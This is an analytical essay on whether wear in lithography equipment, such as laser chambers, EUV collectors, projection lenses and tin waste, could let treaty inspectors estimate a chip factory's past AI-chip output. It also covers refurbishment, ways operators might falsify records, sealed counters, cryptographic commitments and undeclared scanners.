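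According to Fedasiuk and Torres, Huawei aims for 1.6 million logic dies for its AI accelerators in 2026. At 40 good dies per wafer, that takes 40,000 wafers, or about 7 percent of a yearly capacity of 540,000. The well-informed inspector's 16 percent error would be about 86,000 wafers, more than twice as many as the whole AI programme needs.

SMIC could also double its output of AI dies without firing any extra pulses, by making 40,000 fewer wafers of phone processors. Even an error-free count would not reveal the switch, so an inspector would need other evidence, such as which masks the factory had used or how many phone processors Huawei's suppliers had received.

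Exposures do set a ceiling on how many AI chips a factory has made. If it has fired enough pulses for at most 100,000 finished wafers, it cannot have made AI chips on 200,000. This ceiling is tighter than one based on a list of machines because it accounts for idle time. It would be most useful for a factory dedicated to AI chips, where the share a is close to one. For a factory that also makes other chips, like SMIC's, the ceiling is more than ten times Huawei's target.

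The boundaries of a factory can be uncertain too. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States restricts exports to one, while the other can import many tools on the grounds that it makes only older kinds of chip. A wafer could go through scanners in both buildings, so an inspector who counted pulses in only one might miss some of its passes.

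Measuring wear at memory factories would not resolve the ambiguity. AI accelerators need large amounts of DRAM, and Harchandani estimates that AI servers could require about a million DRAM wafers a month by 2030, out of a total of 2.5 million. The rest would supply phones, computers and other servers.

### What ASML's own totals imply

ASML has published running totals of wafers exposed on its EUV scanners, which can be used to test the chain worldwide. Maas and colleagues report that by the first quarter of 2023, ASML had shipped 190 systems and customers had exposed 124 million wafers on them. The total had been 4 million at the end of 2018, 26 million at the end of 2020 and 111 million at the end of 2022.

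These must be wafer passes, although ASML calls them wafers. The fleet exposed 13 million in the first quarter of 2023, or more than 4 million a month. Harchandani puts worldwide production in 2025 at 0.7 million advanced logic wafers and 1.7 million DRAM wafers a month, so there were not enough finished wafers of those kinds to account for the total. (The figures also suggest that ASML receives pass counts from its customers' machines.)

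The number of passes varies greatly from machine to machine. In 2022 the fleet made about 52 million passes, or about 340,000 per system, based on the average of 154 systems that had been shipped by that point in the year. Yet 51 systems exceeded half a million, and the best exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day, a pace that would give 1.1 million in a year. Multiplying the number of scanners by an average would therefore be a poor way to estimate any one factory's output.

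No newer total for the ordinary EUV fleet appears to be public, but shipments allow a rough update. ASML sold 44 EUV systems in 2024, according to heise online, and shipped 48 in 2025, according to OC3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand* (2026). If it shipped about 40 in the last nine months of 2023, close to its 2022 pace, it had shipped about 320 in total by the end of 2025. If each system made 340,000 passes a year, customers would have made roughly 370 million EUV passes by then. The true number of passes could be considerably higher, because newer machines are faster. ASML plans to ship more than 60 systems in 2026.

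This estimate also shows that Harchandani's layer counts cannot apply to every wafer in their categories. If all advanced logic wafers needed 20 EUV passes and all DRAM wafers needed 5, the world would have needed about 270 million passes in 2025. That is about 900,000 for each of some 300 machines, far more than most had achieved in 2022. Many of these wafers probably came from older processes with few or no EUV layers. An inspector who divided the EUV passes of a factory using those processes by 20 would underestimate how many wafers it had finished.

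AI chips account for only a small part of the estimated 370 million EUV passes worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Even if each contained two large dies, at 40 good dies per wafer they would require about a million wafers. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, that would be about 20 million passes, or about 5 percent of the total. A 1 percent error in the total would be 3.7 million passes, enough for 3.7 million AI chips.

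## What replacing and refurbishing parts does to the record

Technicians replace laser chambers, droplet generators and collectors, much as reactor operators change the fuel but leave the graphite in the core. An inspector who wanted a lifetime total would therefore need every worn part that technicians had removed, as well as the ones still in the machine.

Wear on the parts in a machine records only the usually short time since they were last replaced. At the pace Cymer reported in 2017, about 48 billion pulses a year, a chamber replaced every 40 billion pulses covers at most ten months. On a random day, the average chamber would be halfway through its service and cover about five months. Collectors can cover even less. Panici and Ruzic write that in much of the installed base, collectors were replaced about every 100 billion pulses, or every 24 days if the source fired constantly. Newer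 collectors had just begun to reach 1,000 billion pulses, roughly a year's work at a 60 percent duty cycle.

Swapping a collector mirror has also become easier. A visitor's account published by EUV Litho describes new doors that give access to it. On earlier models, technicians had to take apart much of the scanner to reach the mirror.

### Where a worn chamber goes

A factory has a financial reason not to keep its old chambers. Customers paid Cymer less for some new modules if they returned the worn ones, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2010, a filing with the US financial regulator. Cymer could then reuse some of the material, mainly metal components, in later modules. It also ran a plant in South Korea that refurbished chambers from Korea and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. *Cymer to Construct Refurbishment Facility in Korea* (*Photonics.com*, 2000) described refurbishment as routine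 maintenance and gave a target of about 350 chambers in the plant's first year.

Neither Cymer nor Gigaphoton appears to have published which parts are replaced when a chamber is rebuilt. The electrodes almost certainly are, since their erosion usually ends a chamber's life. The amount of metal worn off the old electrodes is the best physical evidence of the pulse count, and melting them down destroys it. The vessel may go back into service, so an inspector can't work out the pulse count from the number of vessels alone. A vessel that had been rebuilt twice could have been through 120 billion pulses, in three periods of 40 billion.

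Gigaphoton's *Next-Generation ArF Excimer Laser, Model GT63A* expands sGRYCOS, the name of the company's chamber technology, as "Sixty Gigaphoton Recycled Chamber Operation System". The name suggests that used chambers, or parts of them, return to service, but the paper does not explain what Gigaphoton recycles. It attributes the chamber's longer life to a new design with stronger pre-ionisation, which prepares the gas for the main discharge, and a robust power supply.

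Replacing a chamber with a later version can change how much the electrodes wear per pulse. Gigaphoton (2014) announced a "Recycle Chamber" that made its immersion lasers 1.2 times as efficient. If a laser needs a sixth less discharge energy for the same light, and electrode wear is proportional to that energy, each pulse removes a sixth less metal. An inspector who used the old wear coefficient would undercount the pulses by about a sixth.

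### Stripping and recoating a collector

A worn collector is worth repairing because it is a large, precisely shaped mirror with damage only near its surface. *LPP collector mirrors* (Feigl, Perske and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to repair one. Feigl's company, optiX fab in Germany, refurbished collectors from ASML's NXE:3100, a pre-production EUV scanner. The longest-lasting of these had run for about 11 months and 120 billion pulses.

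One method keeps most of the original coating and repairs the top. The team mapped the reflectance of one mirror at 3,360 points. Its average was 44.7 percent when new and 39.8 percent after a repair in several steps, about a tenth less than the original. At the loss rate ASML reported in 2021, a mirror would lose that much over 200 billion pulses. An inspector who didn't know about the repair could attribute the loss to that much use, even if the mirror hadn't been back in a scanner since the repair.

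The other method strips off the whole coating and applies a new one. In the team's example, average reflectance rose from 39.8 to 43.8 percent. An inspector who used the earlier coating as the baseline would calculate a negative number of pulses.

Both methods also remove the mixed layers, implanted tin and blisters that might survive ordinary cleaning. Feigl and colleagues found damage only in the top section of the coating, so the layers a partial repair leaves in place would probably contain little evidence of use.

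The base under the coating could be a better place to look. *Recovery of Mo/Si multilayer coated optical substrates*, a University of California patent, describes stripping mirrors with a fluorine-containing gas, which removes the oxidised top, and a chlorine-containing gas, which removes the molybdenum and silicon. The process barely changes the shape or roughness of the fused silica or glass-ceramic underneath, and new coatings on the stripped pieces reached the original reflectance. Any compaction of the glass by EUV light should therefore survive the stripping, although polishing could remove it. This could matter for the scanner's mirrors, where Zeiss has studied such compaction. It would help with collectors only if their bases change measurably under EUV light, and nobody appears to have published a test of that.

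Stripping does not require ASML's help. Rigaku's *Refurbishing Used Optics* describes the same kind of service for X-ray and EUV mirrors. After the company etched one EUV mirror, X-ray measurements showed no sign of the old layers. Rigaku also restored a badly damaged optic that a research facility had used for about ten years.

### Nine in ten returned parts

ASML (2025) reports that it reused 90 percent of the parts returned from customers and its own factories in 2025, up from 88 percent a year earlier. The figure covers everything from small components to whole subsystems, but excludes parts that customers never return. ASML does not give separate rates for collectors or droplet generators.

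If the 90 percent did apply to collectors, only about one retired collector in ten would remain in its worn state. Those would not be a fair sample. They would be the ones workers had failed to repair, probably because the damage was unusually severe, so their average wear would be higher than the average for all retired collectors.

Refurbishment is meant to make old parts perform like new ones. Middleton (2023) writes in *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra* that refurbished parts must meet the same standards as new parts. Middleton also describes a process that ASML developed with its supplier VDL for retrieving, dismantling and draining the buckets that collect liquid tin. To use that tin as a record, an inspector would need someone to weigh it before each draining.

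ASML has repair centres in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China, where workers dismantle returned parts, clean off tin and send the parts to ASML's factories or back to customers. Six major suppliers have also begun buying back returned parts to repair them or take components from them. Because ASML designs parts to fit several kinds of machine, any wear left on a reused component could have come from another factory or country.

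### A census of retired chambers

Suppose nobody has refurbished anything and the inspector can collect every old chamber. A factory runs 20 lasers at 48 billion pulses a year each for three years, or 2,880 billion pulses in total. If technicians change the chambers every 40 billion pulses, the factory retires 72 of them. This counts only one of the two chamber positions in a modern laser, and an inspector who mixed up the two types would double the total.

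The figure of 72 retired chambers is an average for lasers that start the period at different points in the replacement cycle. If all 20 lasers had new chambers on the first day, each would retire three, for a total of 60. The chambers still in the lasers would account for the other 480 billion pulses, a sixth of all pulses in the period, so the inspector would have to examine those chambers too.

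Real chambers would not all be removed at exactly 40 billion pulses. If the removal points were spread evenly between 30 and 40 billion, the average would be 35 billion and the factory would retire about 82 chambers. The standard deviation for a single chamber would be 2.9 billion pulses, or 8 percent of the average. For the mean of 82 chambers, the random error would be about 0.9 percent.

An inspector could therefore get a precise total without measuring any wear, by counting the chambers and multiplying by 35 billion, but only if every chamber is counted and the average is right. If the factory hides 8 of the 82 chambers, the total falls by about a tenth, and the inspector can't tell from the other 74 that any are missing. If the inspector assumes an average of 40 billion instead of 35 billion, the total is 14 percent too high, however many chambers there are.

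Measuring the electrodes could help with the average, but only if the inspector had the right wear coefficient.

A factory that hid one chamber could conceal more than the 100,000 chips at the top of Baker's range for a serious violation, even if each chip contained two dies. Under the earlier assumptions for a factory that has only DUV scanners (27,400 pulses per wafer pass, 98 passes per wafer and 90 percent useful pulses), a chamber's 35 billion pulses are enough for about 12,000 finished wafers, or about 470,000 large dies if every wafer carried AI chips.

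Each laser has two chamber positions, one for the chamber that makes the initial pulses and one for the chamber that amplifies them. The pulse counts of all the chambers used in each position must add up to the same total, which provides a partial check. A factory that hid a chamber from one position would also have to hide the same amount of use from the other to avoid a mismatch.

### Upgrades and unfamiliar suppliers

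An upgrade during the period changes how many pulses a retired chamber represents. Cymer made its 400 or more chamber upgrades within about a year. If the 20 lasers used 30-billion-pulse chambers for the first half of the three years and 40-billion-pulse chambers for the second half, they would retire 48 of the old kind and 36 of the new. An inspector who assumed 40 billion pulses for all 84 would overestimate the total by 17 percent, and one who assumed 30 billion would underestimate it by 12.5 percent.

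The inspector could probably tell the two kinds of chamber apart by examining them, because Cymer redesigned the newer ones with different materials. A purchase list alone might not distinguish them. Vendors' service files could supply the missing dates, since Gigaphoton's *Service&Support* describes a system that lets its headquarters track the replacement plan at every site.

Such files would be complete only if the factory bought all its chambers from the usual vendors. In 2010, Cymer named Gigaphoton as its only competitor in DUV light sources. China now has its own developers. *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography* (2022) was written by Jiang, who worked at both the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing RSLaser, which develops excimer lasers. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2020) judged that China's high-end excimer technology was still well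 behind the best foreign work.

China's chip industry still depends heavily on foreign equipment and, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, relies on stockpiled imports for lithography. Stockpiling makes purchases a less reliable measure of production, even when every part comes from a known vendor, because a factory could buy 50 spare chambers in one year and use them over the next five.

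Export controls could push more of the repair work to Chinese firms. TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025) reports that the US equipment maker Applied Materials had to stop maintaining machines for some Chinese customers. ASML, by contrast, was planning a repair centre in Beijing to replace an older one, according to an ASML representative in DatacenterDynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*. If foreign service ended, a local workshop might build new chambers or put new electrodes into old Cymer vessels, and neither would appear in Cymer's files.

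The average life and wear coefficient of a new supplier's parts would also be unknown. If a domestic chamber lasted only 10 billion pulses, a factory would use four of them in place of each foreign chamber rated for 40 billion. An inspector who applied the foreign rating to the domestic chambers would overestimate their pulses fourfold. There seems to be no public figure for the life of a Chinese lithography chamber.

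### How far back each part goes

The table compares the periods that the parts could cover, using the replacement intervals above and the generator lifetimes published between 2014 and 2019.

| Part | Period covered by one part | What refurbishment can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Excimer laser chamber | About 10 months | Worn electrodes |
| Droplet generator | 100 to 4,000 hours of running | No public description |
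| EUV tin bucket | Since someone last emptied it | The tin |
| EUV collector | 24 days to 8 months of constant firing | Tin film and damaged layers |
| DUV projection lens | Life of the scanner | Damage in any elements that workers replace |
| EUV projection mirrors | Life of the scanner, unless someone recoats them | The coating, but perhaps not compaction in the glass |

An inspector can estimate only a recent total from the consumable parts, unless he or she has an unbroken series of them. A recent total would still be valuable for AI chips, because those sold in the last two years provide most of the world's AI computing power. To cover two years, the inspector would need two or three retired chambers from each position in a laser, plus the one still in service. An EUV source running at a 60 percent duty cycle would go through about 19 collectors in that time if each lasted 100 billion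 pulses, but only about two if each lasted 1,000 billion. Longer-lasting collectors would therefore be easier to account for, although the wear on each one is harder to convert into pulses.

Only the resident optics could support a lifetime total on their own. The DUV projection lens is the best candidate, followed by the glass beneath the EUV mirrors if it keeps its compaction. But a scanner can have more than one owner over its life. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* describes how the company buys back old machines, reconditions them and sells them to other customers. So far it has done this only with DUV scanners. It sold 27 refurbished lithography systems in 2025 and has sold more than 600 in all. Its refurbishment programme covers about 1,000 immersion scanners, from the NXT:1950 to the NXT:1980, and the NXT:1980 family is common in Chinese factories.

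If ASML leaves the lens in place, the new owner receives a scanner whose lens is already worn by the old owner's exposures. Suppose a scanner fires 384 billion pulses in eight years at one factory and 96 billion in two years at the next. Only a fifth of the 480 billion pulses through the lens would be from the second factory. Even if the inspector knew the first factory's count exactly, a 31 percent error in the total, as estimated for compaction, would be about 149 billion pulses, which is more than the second factory fired.

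## How the evidence could be falsified and what inspectors could do

Besides the errors described so far, a factory's operator could alter the evidence deliberately. Evidence in reactor graphite is especially hard to falsify. Only neutrons can change the isotope ratios that GIRM uses, so a state that wanted to hide plutonium would have to replace the graphite or somehow get the right mix of isotopes deep inside it. Surface contamination can be cleaned off before a laboratory measures the sample, and Gesh lists vacuuming, blasting with carbon dioxide beads and etching with plasma as ways to do this. On a collector mirror, however, the tin film on the surface is the evidence, so cleaning destroys it.

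### Hiding output, or inventing it

A factory that made more chips than it declared has to make its parts look less worn or find another explanation for the wear. Finding another explanation takes less effort and doesn't require tampering with the mirrors. Suppose an EUV factory's resist needed 40 millijoules per square centimetre, but the factory declares 50. Inspectors would then assume 25 percent more pulses for each wafer and calculate a fifth fewer wafers than the factory made. If the factory also claims that 15 percent of its pulses went into tests and calibration, when the true share was 5 percent, the estimate falls by another tenth. If the factory had made a million AI dies, inspectors would estimate about 716,000.

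Inspectors could test the declared dose by using it to print a wafer with the declared resist. If the dose is 25 percent too high, the wafer should come out visibly wrong. But this test covers only the current recipe, and the factory may have changed resists several times since the period in question. A false claim about the product is harder to test because it leaves no trace in the wear.

A state might also want to overstate its output. If a treaty set quotas as a share of past production, a higher figure would earn a larger quota. A state with a secret factory could overstate a declared factory's output to account for the secret factory's chips. Wear is easy to add, because firing the source with no wafer in the machine ages the parts much as production does. This mainly takes machine time, which a half-idle factory has to spare.

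Damage in the glass of an assembled lens is easy to add but very hard to remove. This helps an inspector check a limit on production, because the operator can't easily make a busy scanner's lens look unused. Heavy damage is much weaker evidence of high production, because the light that caused it may not have exposed any wafers.

The table ranks the records from easiest to hardest to alter. The order is a judgement based on how each part wears, and nobody appears to have tested it by trying to falsify the records.

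| Record | Ways to understate use | Ways to overstate use |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse counter | Edit the stored number | Edit the stored number |
| Used tin | Hide or recycle some of it | Add tin from elsewhere |
| EUV collector | Clean, recoat or swap the mirror | Fire the source without wafers, or dirty the mirror |
| Laser chamber | Hide a retired chamber or fit new electrodes | Fire the laser without wafers |
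| DUV projection lens | Replace lens elements or swap the whole scanner | Fire the laser through the lens without wafers |

The lens is last because an operator would probably need the manufacturer's help to replace some of its precisely aligned elements, and then people outside the factory would know. Swapping the whole scanner for a lightly used one may be easier. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. To catch a swap, inspectors could compare the serial numbers on the frame and lens with the manufacturer's delivery records.

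### Comparing parts that wear in different ways

The best defence is to compare several parts, because an operator who alters one may leave others untouched. GIRM analysts compare several isotope ratios in much the same way. In a chip factory, an inspector could compare the collector in an EUV source with the tin in its bucket, or the chambers of a DUV scanner with its lens. Each changes through a different process, so cleaning a collector, for example, does not remove tin from the bucket.

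Comparing parts within one machine is simplest because the same pulses wore all of them, so inspectors don't need to know the dose, the number of layers or the yield. If the lens appears to have carried 400 billion pulses and the retired chambers account for only 200 billion, either some chambers are missing or one of the wear coefficients is wrong. Comparing an EUV machine with a DUV machine also requires the factory's recipes, because the machines process the same wafers with separate pulses. At SMIC, inspectors could compare only the chambers and lenses of its DUV scanners.

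Errors in the two estimates of use limit how small a falsification this comparison could detect. The standard errors given earlier were about 22 percent for a collector and 31 percent for compaction in a DUV lens. If neither part has been tampered with, a weighted average of the two estimates has a standard error of about 18 percent. But to detect tampering, the inspector needs the difference between them, which has a standard error of about 38 percent. If technicians cleaned a collector so that it showed a third too little use, and left the lens alone, the discrepancy would be smaller than one standard error, and the inspector would have no reason to suspect tampering.

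With 30 scanners of each kind, the random error in the difference would fall to about 7 percent, and a discrepancy of a third would be obvious. But if each of the two wear coefficients is also uncertain by 10 percent, the total error is about 16 percent, and the same discrepancy is only about two standard errors. Inspectors who treated a discrepancy of two standard errors as proof of cheating would also accuse honest operators, because about two of every 50 untouched machines would fail the test by chance.

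The operator also controls all the parts and knows what the inspectors will compare. Firing the source without wafers ages most of a machine's parts together, so comparing their wear can't reveal that the factory has overstated its output. Nor can it reveal a false recipe, which doesn't alter any part. If the factory leaves a scanner off its list, nobody will compare that scanner's parts.

However, a consistent forgery would involve many people. Technicians would have to falsify the pulse counter, remove chambers from the store and adjust the weight of the tin waste by matching amounts. An engineer who remembers a missing chamber may be better evidence than the chambers that remain. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and list chip production among the claims these methods could check.

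### Seals, counters and pieces of glass

Inspectors could get much better evidence if they prepared before the production they want to measure. PNNL is developing such a method for research reactors. It starts with installing a purpose-built coupon, a small sample holder containing hafnium, according to *Hafnium Isotope Ratio Method for Enhanced Safeguards at Research Reactors* (2019). The coupon works much like the monitor tags mentioned earlier. In a presentation, Gesh (2005) suggests using isotope ratios to detect changes at research reactors, such as an operator replacing reflector material with targets that produce plutonium.

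A scanner could also have a coupon, such as a small piece of fused silica at the edge of the laser beam, although nobody appears to have proposed one. Inspectors would cut it from a block of glass they had already tested, measure it when new and keep a matching piece for calibration. That would remove two of the worst problems with a projection lens, the unknown glass and the unknown starting state. If the light reached the coupon before the mask, the printed patterns would not affect it either. The earlier check on two samples of the same glass came within about 5 percent, but only for about 8 million pulses. Over a year's 48 billion pulses the error could be much larger, and inspectors would still need to know how strong the pulses were.

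A sealed pulse counter would be far more accurate. If it missed one pulse in a thousand, its total would be off by 0.1 percent. It needs only a light sensor near the beam and a memory, both in a case that shows any attempt to open it. In an EUV machine, the sensor would have to detect the EUV light itself, because the laser may fire without hitting any tin. An operator could still cover or disconnect the sensor. Inspectors would then have the coupon as a rough backup, if the operator had left it in place.

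Even with an exact pulse count, a well-informed inspector's estimate of the number of AI dies would have an error of about 16 percent, because of the steps between pulses and chips. Measuring closer to the finished product would avoid some of those steps. The monitors Baker suggests putting on the machines would let inspectors count the wafers entering each scanner. That would eliminate the 10 percent error in pulses per wafer pass and reduce the total error to about 12 percent. If inspectors instead counted finished wafers at the factory gate, the main remaining error would be the 10 percent in the number of good dies per wafer.

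Pulse counters would still be worth having because finished wafers are easy to hide. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, or about 1,000 good dies at 40 per wafer, so 100 carriers could hold 100,000 dies. An operator might get those carriers past a gate, but printing the wafers would still have required pulses from the light source.

Inspectors also need to account for the parts that leave the machines. Baker describes a rule for AI chips that would also work for laser chambers. Each chip has a unique number, and a site must keep chips for a minimum period so inspectors can ask to see a random sample. For chambers, the factory would report each removal immediately and store the chamber for a few months. A hidden chamber would then show up as a missing number, which solves the main problem with counting only the chambers the factory presents.

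A modest sample would be enough to find serious fraud. In the earlier example, 82 chambers were retired from one position in 20 lasers over three years. If 8 of them had false histories and inspectors opened 20 at random, the sample would include at least one of the 8 about nine times in ten. The inspectors would still have to recognise it. They could probably spot a chamber with three times its declared use, but not one with 10 percent more.

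Storing worn parts would delay refurbishment. Inspectors could avoid most of the delay by examining the electrodes at the refurbishment plant, just before workers remove them. This would also be more secure, as long as the plant does not belong to the operator or its government.

### What treaty proposals ask of chip factories

Proposals for AI treaties have concentrated on future production. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them. Six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories, and two would cap the number of chips factories make. Their comparison has no category for physical evidence of past output.

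The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives inspectors a basis for examining scanners, because it explicitly counts lithography equipment as AI chip manufacturing equipment and creates a technical division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would halt production at any factory where tracking is impossible. They consider this feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. The threat of a shutdown gives an operator a strong reason to accept counters and seals, but inspectors couldn't learn from a shutdown what the factory made the year before.

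Cryptography could protect some of that history without any inspection. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya proposes that TSMC make a cryptographic commitment now to its list of the chips it has made. Factories typically burn an identifier into each die during testing by blowing tiny fuses. The identifier usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Inspectors can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Nobody can restore a blown fuse electrically, so to forge a chosen identifier, a cheat would have to expose the silicon and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam.

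TSMC would run each chip number on the list through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It would then hash the fingerprints together in pairs, and repeat this with the results until only one was left. TSMC would publish only this last fingerprint, which is called the root of a Merkle tree. To prove later that a certain chip was on a list of a million, it would need to reveal that chip's number and about 20 intermediate fingerprints, but none of the other numbers. If anyone later changed even one entry, the list would no longer match the published root.

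For most purposes this is much better evidence than scanner wear. It is exact, costs almost nothing, and covers individual chips, so it could distinguish AI processors from phone processors if the list includes each chip's model. But it proves only that nobody has changed the list since TSMC published the root. The list could have left out some chips from the beginning. nacicankaya considers this worry contrived, since someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and pressure TSMC without anyone noticing. That is a fair answer for TSMC's past production, but it is less convincing for a factory whose own government wants the chips, or for chips made after treaty talks have begun.

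Inspectors could use exposures to check roughly whether such a list is complete. If the list contained chips from 300,000 wafers and the factory's scanners had fired enough pulses for 500,000, the shortfall would be 40 percent, two and a half times the well-informed inspector's error of 16 percent. The factory would have to explain where the other wafers went.

The same technique could protect the records that inspectors need for that calculation. A factory could publish a fingerprint of its pulse counts, recipes and part numbers every day, starting now. An inspector who arrived in 2027 would have data for 2026 that nobody could have rewritten after the treaty talks. The factory could still enter false numbers, but it would have to do so before knowing which parts the inspectors would examine or what the treaty would limit.

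Factories will object that inspections expose trade secrets. Baker lists the protection of commercial secrets among the pressures that shaped nuclear verification talks. Chipmakers have good reason to worry. nacicankaya notes that in August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images.

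The measures differ greatly in how much they would reveal about a factory. A fingerprint reveals almost nothing, and a sealed counter that displays one total every three months reveals only how busy a machine has been. But to reduce the error from 64 percent to 16 percent, the inspector needs recipes and yields, which factories will be especially reluctant to share because they are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets.

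One compromise is to keep the sensitive data inside the factory. Scher and colleagues propose this for AI training data, which inspectors could examine under supervision, with a log of what they opened and safeguards against copying. Inspectors could read lithography recipes in the same way and leave with only the calculated wafer count. Baker argues that states accepted comparable intrusions for nuclear weapons, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their bases were. However, those governments were disclosing their own secrets, and a private chipmaker may be more worried about competitors than about foreign armies.

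### Machines that no inspector knows about

None of these measures works on a scanner that inspectors don't know about. Baker's review of nuclear inspections suggests that such hidden scanners are the greater danger. It found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. The same inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. International inspectors investigated such facilities in four states, and in three of those states the investigations began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies.

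In June 2026 the United States and ASML argued publicly about whether such a machine existed. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one. It called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

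Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute. US officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications of bad faith by ASML, but declined to share them. ASML argues that nobody could secretly move or run a machine that weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing. Many in the industry agreed. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) describes scepticism and even ridicule of the US suspicion, since the machines arrive in huge cargo planes and customers need extensive help to install and calibrate them. These practical difficulties make the suspicion unlikely to be true, but they don't establish where the machines are.

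ASML could provide such an account. By the earlier estimate, it had shipped only about 320 EUV systems by the end of 2025. Inspectors could visit every one and check its serial number, which would be far easier than finding 20 million chips. The effort would be worthwhile because, at the 2022 average of 340,000 passes a year and 20 passes per wafer, a single scanner could print the EUV layers of 17,000 wafers a year. Those wafers would hold about 680,000 large dies, more than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 target for its AI accelerators.

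A count of complete machines would miss one assembled from parts. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year with the help of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. The project got parts by salvaging older ASML machines and buying from second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that concealed the buyer. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from it by 2028 but that 2030 was more realistic.

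Inspectors would therefore have to track major components as well as machines, and watch workers destroy any that are retired. Baker proposes supervised destruction for AI chips and chipmaking machines. The Shenzhen project shows that a state can keep a large lithography programme out of the news for years, though foreign intelligence agencies may have known about it. The project is consistent with Koopmanschap and Barten's view that secret factories can't yet make frontier AI chips, because a machine that produces light is still far from a working factory.

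The latest public evidence also suggests that Chinese EUV machines are some years away. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype light source, a fortieth as powerful as ASML's strongest commercial source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, and see the announcements partly as political signals and appeals for funding.

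A machine too slow for commercial use can still matter, however, to a state that is hiding production. ASML's NXE:3600D has a source of roughly 350 watts, exposes each wafer for about 13.5 seconds, and prints 160 wafers an hour. With a 15-watt source and equally good optics, each wafer would need more than five minutes of light, and the machine would print about 11 an hour. Running nonstop for a year, it would make some 97,000 passes. That is enough for about 195,000 large dies if each wafer needs 20 passes and yields 40 good dies. No prototype would approach this upper limit, and Reuters' sources say China lags most in optics. Even so, the limit is above the 100,000 chips at the top of Baker's range for a serious violation.

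Home-grown DUV machines are a more immediate problem. No foreign supplier would have a delivery record, a service file or a pulse count for any of them. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun to produce immersion scanners of its own design and is moving towards limited commercial use. Output is still very small, at five machines a year against 130 for ASML, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

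By the earlier estimate, a busy immersion scanner makes about 1.75 million passes a year. At 98 passes per wafer, it could produce about 18,000 finished wafers, or 710,000 large dies. The Chinese machines are probably slower and less precise, so they would produce fewer good chips.

Wear in the declared scanners could still provide indirect evidence of undeclared ones. If investigators found more chips in use than the declared scanners could have printed, some of those chips must have come from elsewhere. The gap would have to be large, though, because at SMIC's estimated capacity, the well-informed inspector's error of about 86,000 wafers a year exceeds what four hidden scanners could print.
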